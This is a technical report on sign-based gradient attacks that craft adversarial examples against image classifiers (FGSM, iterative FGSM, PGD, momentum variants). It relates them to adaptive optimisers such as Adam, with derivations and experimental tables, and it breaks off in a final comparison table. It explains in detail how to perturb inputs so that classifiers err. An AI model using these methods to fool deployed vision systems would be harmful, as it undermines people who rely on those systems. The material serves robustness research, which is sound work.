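# Sign-based gradient attacks and their relation to adaptive optimisers

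## The optimisation problem behind an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns neural networks that classify images. To find a damaging alteration, an attacker usually computes the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction (up or down) in which the loss grows and the rate at which it grows. Many attacks, called sign-based or signed attacks, use only the direction and move every pixel value by the same amount. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which engineers use to train neural networks, also even out differences in size between gradient coordinates. Without their record of past gradients, they make the same move as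 a signed attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration of an adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, according to the sign of its gradient, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a human. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, and a difference that small should not change a good classifier's output. GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, which suggests that the pattern was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

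### Maximising the loss inside a box

Write $x$ for the original image, a list of $d$ pixel values, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for the altered image. The loss $J(x', y)$ is nearly always the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0, 255]^d .$$

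The max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute coordinate of a vector. The budget $\varepsilon$ is therefore the most that any single pixel value can change, and each value can change by that much regardless of the others. The allowed images fill a box around $x$, which the second condition restricts to the valid pixel range. With a budget of 8, for example, a value of 250 can rise only to 255. Some papers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write the same budget as 8/255.

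A budget on Euclidean length behaves differently from one on the max norm. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) points out that if all $d$ coordinates move by $\varepsilon$, the max norm of the change is still $\varepsilon$ but its Euclidean length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is about $388\varepsilon$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy for it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that none of their attacks guarantees a wrong label. The problem above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label, so each step decreases a loss instead of increasing it.

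The network's weights do not appear in the formula. Kurakin and colleagues leave them out on purpose, because an attack never changes them. In training it is the other way round: the images and labels stay fixed, and the algorithm moves the weights to lower the average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two problems into a single expression,

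$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack on one image with the weights held still. The outer minimum is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images in order to withstand them. Dong and colleagues take the parallel further and describe an attacker as "training" an adversarial example on the models at hand, with success against an unseen model playing the part of generalisation. If that is right, tricks from training ought to carry over to attacks, and their own method borrows one.

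Because the loss is not concave in the image, a gradient method may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The maxima it reached lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the starting point makes little difference to the loss reached. However, all of the runs used signed steps, so they don't show whether another kind of step would reach a higher loss.

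### Update rules for the attacks

Let $g_t = \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$ be the gradient at the current image $x_t$, and let $\Pi$ be the operation that clips each pixel value back into the allowed set. Kurakin and colleagues clip each value to the interval $[\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon), \min(255, x_i + \varepsilon)]$. Clipping returns the nearest allowed image, so $\Pi$ is a projection.

The **projected gradient method** is the standard algorithm for a constrained problem of this sort:

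$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha_t\, g_t\big).$$

This is a raw gradient step. A pixel value whose gradient is ten times larger moves ten times further, unless the clip stops it.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and takes a single step of the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g_0).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" derived the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as linear around $x$. Under that approximation, no other change within the max-norm budget raises the loss more. The method requires one gradient computation. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, it made a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

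**I-FGSM** repeats the signed step with a fresh gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big), \qquad x_0 = x .$$

Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method". They moved each pixel value by 1 per step and ran $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\, 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which comes to 20 steps for a budget of 16. Later papers, including that of Dong and colleagues, usually set $\alpha = \varepsilon / T$ for $T$ steps, so that the image cannot leave the box even without clipping. With this step size, a pixel value reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, whereas with 20 unit steps and a budget of 16 it can still reach the edge if two of the steps go the opposite way.

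The **PGD attack** of Mądry and colleagues uses the same signed update but starts from a random point in the box, and its step size can be chosen independently of the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained against 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack relies on the clip to stay inside the box. In a parenthetical remark, they justify using the sign on the practical ground that it "makes the choice of the step size simpler", without claiming that signed steps reach a higher loss.

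**MI-FGSM**, from Dong and colleagues, adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big),$$

with $m_0 = 0$, $x_0 = x$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$. The norm $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. Dividing by it would change nothing if the sign followed immediately, since the sign ignores any common positive factor. Here it decides how much each step counts in the total, and Dong and colleagues added it because they saw the scale of the gradient vary from one iteration to the next. Setting the decay factor $\mu$ to 0 gives back I-FGSM. In their main experiments they set it to 1, which weights all past normalised gradients equally. They wanted a steadier direction of travel, because I-FGSM tends to settle into maxima peculiar to the network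 under attack, and examples found there seldom fool other networks. The method won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 adversarial competition.

The abbreviation "PGD", for projected gradient descent, is confusing because it has two meanings. In the optimisation literature, it means a raw gradient step followed by projection. In the attack literature, it means the signed procedure of Mądry and colleagues, who describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative loss although their formula takes the sign of the gradient. Even two papers with the same first author use the term differently. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) uses "PGD" for the textbook method, while *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the attack and calls the textbook method "PGM". Below, "PGD attack" always means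 the signed version, and "projected gradient method" the textbook one.

### AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam

Training algorithms lower a loss, so their update rules contain a minus sign, which an attacker has to change to a plus. In the formulas below, $w_t$ is the weight vector at step $t$ (counted from 1), and $g_t$ is now the gradient with respect to those weights. Every operation applies to each coordinate separately.

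Duchi, Hazan and Singer, in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, introduced AdaGrad:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_s^2}} .$$

AdaGrad gives equal weight to every squared gradient since the start. It was designed with sparse data in mind, such as text, where a rare word may be very informative. A coordinate that has rarely had a nonzero gradient has a small divisor, so it takes a large step when one arrives. Another version also uses products between different coordinates, but it needs a matrix square root that may be impractical in high dimensions.

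The divisor in AdaGrad can only grow, and the steps shrink accordingly. RMSProp avoids this with a moving average:

$$v_t = 0.9\, v_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

RMSProp gives the most weight to recent squared gradients, and one from 22 steps back counts for about a tenth as much as the newest. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016), Geoffrey Hinton proposed RMSProp in an online course and never published it as a paper. Lecture slides hosted by the University of Toronto present it as the mini-batch version of "just using the sign of the gradient". A mini-batch is the small sample of data used to compute the gradient in one training step.

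Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, averages the gradient as well as its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \delta} .$$

Adam keeps a moving average of recent gradients, including their signs, and another of their squares over a longer period. The default decay rates are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ for the gradients and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ for the squares. Both averages start at zero, so the two divisions in the second line correct early values that would otherwise be too small. The constant $\delta$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba write it as $\epsilon$, which this report uses for the budget.

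If one coordinate has a gradient of exactly 1 at each of 100 steps, AdaGrad's divisor grows to $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and its step shrinks to $\alpha/10$, while RMSProp and Adam still take steps of almost exactly $\alpha$. All these step lengths would be almost the same if the gradient had been 1,000 throughout. All three methods multiply each coordinate of the gradient, or of its running average in Adam's case, by its own positive number. These multipliers form a diagonal preconditioner, and each one is the effective step size for its coordinate.

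### What the attacker can see, and how to score the attack

All of the attack rules above need a gradient, and whether an attacker can compute one depends on their access to the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights and computes the gradient exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a surrogate model, a different network whose gradients are available, and then tries it on the target. With query access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by submitting inputs to the target and reading its outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) classes both transfer and query attacks as "black-box" and reserves "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.

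Papers often report white-box results as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This figure depends on the attack as well as the network, and a stronger attack lowers it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against their own attack classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM with a budget of 8, to 50.0% under 7 steps of the PGD attack, and to 45.8% under 20 steps. Robust accuracy is at best an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the most damaging image in the box.

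The attacker's access to the network matters as much as the number of steps. Accuracy was 64.2% when the 7-step examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images, which is barely below the accuracy on clean images.

The usual measure of a transfer attack is the transfer rate, the share of examples built on a surrogate model that also fool another model. Dong and colleagues measured it with a budget of 16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, all of which the tested networks classified correctly before the attack. FGSM examples built on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and a related one, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time. The 28.2% is a share of all 1,000 examples, including those that failed to fool Inception v3.

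A high transfer rate and a low robust accuracy both favour the attacker, but neither can be converted directly into the other, because robust accuracy normally counts images that the network misclassified before the attack. In the CIFAR-10 case, the 20-step attack reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, so about 52% of the images classified correctly at first were still classified correctly afterwards, provided the attack did not correct any of the others.

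Tao and colleagues (2025) observe that, in optimisation generally, the sign of the gradient is popular mainly in distributed computing, where it reduces the data that machines must send one another. An attacker working on one image has no such bottleneck, so this does not explain why attackers discard the magnitudes normally kept in optimisation theory. The link to Adam may explain it, or the box-shaped budget, momentum and the choice of step size may explain more.

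## Why one signed step is optimal for a linear loss

The box-shaped budget is enough on its own to justify the sign, provided that the loss is linear in the image. With gradient $g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$ at the original image, the linear approximation is

$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker can influence only the sum. For every perturbation $\delta$ in the box,

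$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| \;=\; \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

The first inequality becomes an equality when each $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, and the second when every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$. The FGSM perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ meets both conditions, so it increases the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the largest increase possible within the box.

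The proof works because a box constraint lets each pixel value move independently of the others. Moving a pixel value with a tiny gradient adds little to the loss, but it doesn't reduce how far any other pixel value can move. Clipping to the valid pixel range doesn't change this, since a clipped value still moves as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss.

A perturbation with random signs uses just as much of the budget but does not increase the loss on average. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect when they trained maxout networks. A network trained on images with a random $\pm\varepsilon$ added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples.

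### Dual norms and other budgets

The same question has a different answer for each norm. The most that a linear loss can gain per unit of budget is the dual norm of the gradient,

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} g^\top \delta .$$

The proof above shows that the dual of the max norm is the L1 norm. If the budget limits the L2 norm (Euclidean length), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points along $g$, so the best perturbation is the normalised gradient. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the best perturbation changes only the coordinate where the gradient is largest in absolute value.

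| Norm that the budget limits to ε | Best perturbation | Gain | Gain for g = (3, 1, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ε · sign(g) | ε × L1 norm of g | 0.55 |
| L2 norm | ε · g / (L2 norm of g) | ε × L2 norm of g | 0.34 |
| L1 norm | ε in one coordinate, the one with the largest gradient | ε × max norm of g | 0.30 |

The same three rules appear in optimisation theory as signed descent, gradient descent and coordinate descent. The problem fixes the norm for an attacker with a max-norm budget, but someone designing an optimiser has to justify the choice. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, doubt that the max norm of a flat list of weights is relevant to deep learning, because a network's weights come in matrices. They attribute its usefulness to the coincidence that it equals a norm that does respect the matrix structure.

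### Four coordinates and three ways to compare

For the gradient in the table, $g = (3, 1, -1, 0.5)$, and a budget of 0.1, the signed step is $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. It increases the loss by $0.1 \times 5.5 = 0.55$.

A raw gradient step has to be scaled down until its largest coordinate fits in the box. The scaled step is $(0.1, 0.033, -0.033, 0.017)$, which raises the loss by 0.375. The other three coordinates move much less than the box allows.

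The signed step has an L2 length of 0.2. A step of that length along the gradient is $(0.179, 0.060, -0.060, 0.030)$. It gains 0.67, more than the signed step, but its first coordinate exceeds the budget by 79%. Clipping that coordinate to 0.1 reduces the gain to about 0.43. A much longer gradient step, $0.2g = (0.6, 0.2, -0.2, 0.1)$, does better after clipping because it becomes exactly the signed step.

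So either method can gain more on the same linear loss, depending on how step size is measured. A step along the gradient gains at least as much as a sign step of the same L2 norm, but the sign step gains at least as much when the two have the same max norm. A comparison of the methods therefore means little unless it states which norm is held equal.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats the angle between the gradient and its sign as a bias that pushes the image away from the optimum. When no coordinate of the gradient is zero, the cosine of that angle is $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2)$. In the example it is 0.82, which is also the ratio of the two gains, 0.55 and 0.67. The objection fails for one step on a linear loss in a box, because a step along the gradient that stays in the box moves only the coordinates with the largest gradient magnitude to their limits. It may be stronger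 when the loss is curved and the attacker takes many steps.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that either the raw gradient or its sign works, and that taking the sign makes little difference in high dimensions. Whether that is right depends on how the sizes of the two steps are matched. Suppose that the gradient's coordinates followed a bell curve centred on zero. In high dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and its sign would be about 0.80, so at equal L2 length the signed step would gain only about a fifth less than the raw step. But for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest coordinate would be more than four standard deviations from zero, so a raw step scaled down to fit the box would gain less than a third as much as the signed step.

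Unequal budgets also affect the most direct experiment on the question. Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient on the Performance of CNN*, compared FGSM with a single raw step, $x' = x + \varepsilon g$, using the same $\varepsilon$ in both formulas. The max norm of the change is $\varepsilon$ for FGSM, but for the raw step it is $\varepsilon$ times the largest absolute gradient coordinate, which varies from image to image. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) had already used a scaled version of the raw step to find a greater variety of adversarial examples, and noted that signed perturbations cover almost the whole image, including the background.

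| Network and data | Clean accuracy | ε | Accuracy after signed step | Accuracy after raw step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.54% | 0.05 | 0.20% | 42.70% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.54% | 0.30 | 0.00% | 26.39% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.43% | 0.05 | 1.94% | 4.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.43% | 0.30 | 3.15% | 3.01% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.35% | 0.30 | 5.99% | 73.65% |

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the raw step can fool a network with noise that people can't see, whereas the signed step's noise is visible. But the raw step's perturbations may have been smaller, which would explain both why they were harder to see and why they did less damage in most of the tests. The raw step may have nearly matched the signed step for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only because this network had larger gradients. The figures show that raw steps can work, but not that they do more damage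 than signed steps for the same amount of change.

### The claim that networks are too linear

Beyond the optimality of FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity causes adversarial examples, which researchers had previously attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a model computes a score $w^\top x$ from $n$ pixel values, and the weights have an average absolute size of $m$, a signed perturbation changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, although each pixel value changes by only $\varepsilon$.

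This account is exact for logistic regression, a simple two-class model. The loss is an increasing function of a linear score, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the box. In one model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks behave much like linear models, because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. One example is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The researchers' main evidence was that an attack derived from a linear approximation worked well. They also found that when a deep maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example built on the maxout network, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when they compared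 the maxout network with a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear approximation directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into pieces and is exactly linear on each. They found a way to compute every piece that a straight line crosses, and applied it to lines from images to FGSM examples that had fooled the network. These lines crossed many pieces, so the network was not linear over that distance. In ordinary networks on one of their datasets, the median line to an FGSM example had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

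Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%. FGSM had succeeded on these images even though the linear approximation was poor, which weakens the main evidence for the linearity hypothesis. The implication for the choice of step is less clear, because a gradient that doubles in size without changing sign counts as a large error but leaves the signed step unchanged.

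In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) argued that linearity protects a network. They found that extra training on adversarial examples made the loss much less curved around each image. To test whether the lower curvature helped cause robustness or was a side effect, they trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% after normal training and 43.7% after adversarial training.

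The formula $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ is consistent with both sides. It explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues said. Linearity makes the damage easy to predict, but even a perfectly linear loss is safe if the L1 norm of its gradient is small.

### Curvature and guaranteed progress

When the loss curves, the gradient changes during the step, and the attacker needs a limit on how fast. A loss is smooth in the max norm, with constant $L_\infty$, if for any two images

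$$\|\nabla J(x') - \nabla J(x)\|_1 \le L_\infty \|x' - x\|_\infty .$$

The change in the image appears in the max norm and the change in the gradient in its dual. It follows that

$$J(x + \delta) \ge J(x) + g^\top \delta - \frac{L_\infty}{2}\|\delta\|_\infty^2 ,$$

so a signed step of length $\alpha$ raises the loss by at least $\alpha\|g\|_1 - L_\infty\alpha^2/2$. The guarantee is greatest at $\alpha = \|g\|_1/L_\infty$, where it equals $\|g\|_1^2/(2L_\infty)$. Beyond twice that length, the step might lower the loss. The same argument in the L2 norm, with its own constant $L_2$, guarantees $\|g\|_2^2/(2L_2)$ for the best raw gradient step.

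Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, compared the two guarantees for minimisation, where the algebra is the same with the signs reversed. The signed guarantee divided by the raw one is

$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2} \cdot \frac{L_2}{L_\infty} .$$

The first factor lies between 1 and $d$ and is large when the gradient is spread evenly over its coordinates. In the four-coordinate example it is 2.69. The second factor can only weaken the signed step's guarantee, because $L_\infty$ is always at least $L_2$ and can be up to $d$ times larger. In the example, the signed step has the better guarantee only if $L_\infty$ is less than 2.69 times $L_2$.

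The gap between the constants depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue in absolute terms sets $L_2$, whichever way its eigenvector points. For $L_\infty$ the direction matters. If the loss is quadratic and its Hessian $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, Balles and colleagues prove that

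$$L_\infty \le \frac{\sum_{i,j} |H_{ij}|}{\sum_i |H_{ii}|} \sum_i \lambda_i .$$

The bound is low when the Hessian's entries are concentrated on the diagonal and its top eigenvalue is far above the average. Their conditions for preferring signed descent are these two and a gradient that is not too sparse. A loss that curves in only one direction shows why the diagonal matters. If that direction is a unit vector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $L_2 = \lambda$ and $L_\infty = \lambda\|v\|_1^2$. The two constants are equal when $v$ lies along a single coordinate, but $L_\infty$ is $d$ times larger when $v$ is spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates.

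Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, measured the effect on a quadratic loss with 1,000 coordinates. After 100 steps, signed descent had reached an average loss of 0.00022, against 0.00887 for a method that rescales the whole gradient by a single number. They then rotated the loss, which keeps the eigenvalues but moves the eigenvectors away from the coordinate axes. Rotation does not affect the rescaling method, but the final loss of signed descent rose with each larger rotation, up to 0.00978, and its advantage disappeared. Their theory for Adam itself needs a stronger kind of smoothness.

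### Curvature with respect to pixels

Balles and colleagues studied how networks train, so their loss is a function of the weights. They cite earlier studies that found both properties, to some degree, in the Hessian with respect to the weights. For an attack, the relevant Hessian is the one with respect to the pixel values, which is a different matrix.

The eigenvalue condition probably holds for pixels too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues at 100 CIFAR-10 test images, did the same for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and found that only a few eigenvalues were large. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reported the top eigenvalue for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images but not the average, so the ratio remains unknown.

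The evidence for the diagonal condition is indirect, because no one seems to have measured it directly for pixels. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found strong concentration on the diagonal both before and after training, but for the Hessian with respect to the inputs of each layer's nonlinearity, not the pixels. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) studied the boundary between classes in image space and found that the directions of greatest curvature look like small striped patches. Each patch covers a group of neighbouring pixels, so these directions are neither aligned with one coordinate nor spread over the whole image.

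An attacker may also need these conditions less than an optimiser does. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived an exact formula for the input Hessian of a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss and showed that this Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Within one linear piece of the network, the loss can therefore only curve upwards, which limits an optimiser's progress but raises the attacker's loss by more than the linear approximation predicts. The loss can bend downwards only where the step crosses from one piece to another. Consistent with this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, for a quadratic loss with two classes, their bounds on the smallest successful L2 perturbation fall as the top eigenvalue rises. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) also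 relates robustness to the size of the input Hessian, for Lp budgets in general.

Singla and colleagues proved something more specific for a network that is almost certain of its answer and has many classes to choose from. Its input Hessian has nearly all its curvature in one direction, parallel to the gradient. With $\lambda$ for that curvature, the second-order approximation to the gain is

$$g^\top\delta + \frac{\lambda}{2\|g\|_2^2}\,(g^\top\delta)^2 .$$

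This expression depends on the perturbation only through $g^\top\delta$, so the signed step that maximises the linear term also maximises the whole expression. Curvature is therefore not a reason to reject FGSM in this case. It doesn't favour signed steps over raw gradient steps either, because $L_\infty$ becomes $\lambda\|g\|_1^2/\|g\|_2^2$ and both steps have the same guaranteed progress.

Real networks fit this picture to varying degrees, and any network fits it less well once the attack has lowered its confidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.90 after extra training on adversarial examples. Two random directions would give about 0.02. With a budget of 4, FGSM reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 38.0%, while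 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. One signed step was therefore nearly as effective as 20 PGD steps after the extra training, but much less effective before it. The extra training both reduced the curvature and aligned it with the gradient, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

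## Signed and raw gradients over many steps

FGSM is optimal for one step on a linear loss, but white-box attackers usually take many steps on a curved loss. Over many steps, raw-gradient attacks can catch up with signed ones, because even a pixel value that moves slowly can reach the edge of the box if its gradient keeps the same sign. How many values reach the edge depends on how widely the gradients differ in size and on how the attack treats values already there.

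### How quickly pixel values reach the edge

In the PGD attack, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by $\alpha$ at each step. If its gradient keeps the same sign, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the allowed range after $\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps, and clipping then keeps it there until the sign reverses.

If the loss is linear with the earlier gradient $g = (3, 1, -1, 0.5)$ and the budget is 0.1, signed steps of 0.025 bring all four coordinates to the edge in four steps, for the maximum gain of 0.55. Raw steps scaled to move the first coordinate by the same 0.025 move the last by only 0.0042, so it needs 24 steps to reach the edge. After seven of these raw steps, the perturbation is $(0.1, 0.058, -0.058, 0.029)$ and the gain is 0.43.

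To bring the last coordinate to the edge within seven steps, the attacker has to make the steps about 3.4 times longer, and the first coordinate then covers 86% of the budget in a single step. This is harmless on a linear loss, but on a curved loss the gradient may reverse before the end of such a long step, so the coordinate overshoots. The gradient of a real image has thousands of coordinates, many of them close to zero, and a raw-gradient attack uses the same step size for all of them.

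### Small gradients and large step sizes

The whole gradient may also be tiny. Liu and Tsang (2020) found in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* that most coordinates of the raw gradient on MNIST lie between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. With the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, a raw-gradient attack would need a step size between 3,000 and 30,000 to move such a coordinate by the full budget in one step.

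The cross-entropy loss is partly responsible. Write $z_i$ for the network's score for class $i$ (its logit) and $p_i$ for the probability that the network derives from it. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1 - p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero, so the gradient is too. The gradient grows as the attack begins to work. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. With raw gradients, a step size that suits the start of such an attack is far too large for the end.

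Taking the sign of the gradient removes any scale factor that all the coordinates share. Dividing the gradient by its norm also does this, but keeps the relative sizes of the coordinates. Neither helps if the computer has rounded the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network's logits were so large that almost every gradient coordinate was rounded to zero, and 100 steps of the PGD attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing the network's predicted classes, and the attack then reduced accuracy much further.

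### Seven steps against robust networks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared signed and raw steps after tuning the step size for each. They searched step sizes from $0.2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ for signed steps, and from 1 to more than 30,000 for raw ones. They also tested their own method, Raw Gradient Descent (RGD), which uses raw gradients but lets a hidden copy of the perturbation grow beyond the box.

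The paper's most detailed results are for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. In the table, "Raw" refers to the projected gradient method, and the last three columns give the share of pixel values at the edge of the box.

| Step | Robust accuracy, signed | Robust accuracy, raw | Robust accuracy, RGD | At edge, signed | At edge, raw | At edge, RGD |
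|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 52.80% | 50.36% | 47.58% | 52.5% | 39.6% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% | 74.5% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| 4 | 44.89% | 45.58% | 43.97% | 78.1% | 52.2% | 64.3% |
| 5 | 43.84% | 44.98% | 43.40% | 83.2% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 43.43% | 44.68% | 43.04% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

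After seven steps, the signed attack had moved 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the box. The raw attack had moved 59.1% there and left many of the others at or near zero, where they started. The signed attack did 1.35 percentage points more damage than the raw one. But RGD did more damage than either with only 70.6% of values at the edge, so an attack can be strong without moving every value there.

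The signed figures also give an idea of how often gradients reverse. The first row fits a step of about 5, because a step of that size from a uniformly random start moves 5/16 of the values, or 31%, to the edge. If no gradient had changed sign, about 94% of values would have been at the edge after three steps and all of them after four. The measured shares were 74.5% and 78.1%, so probably at least a fifth of pixel values had a reversed or zero gradient at least once by the fourth step.

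Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison on other robust networks. The two ResNet-18 networks marked A and B come from different research groups.

| Data and budget | Network | Signed | Raw | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | WideResNet-28 | 37.53% | 40.93% | 37.19% |
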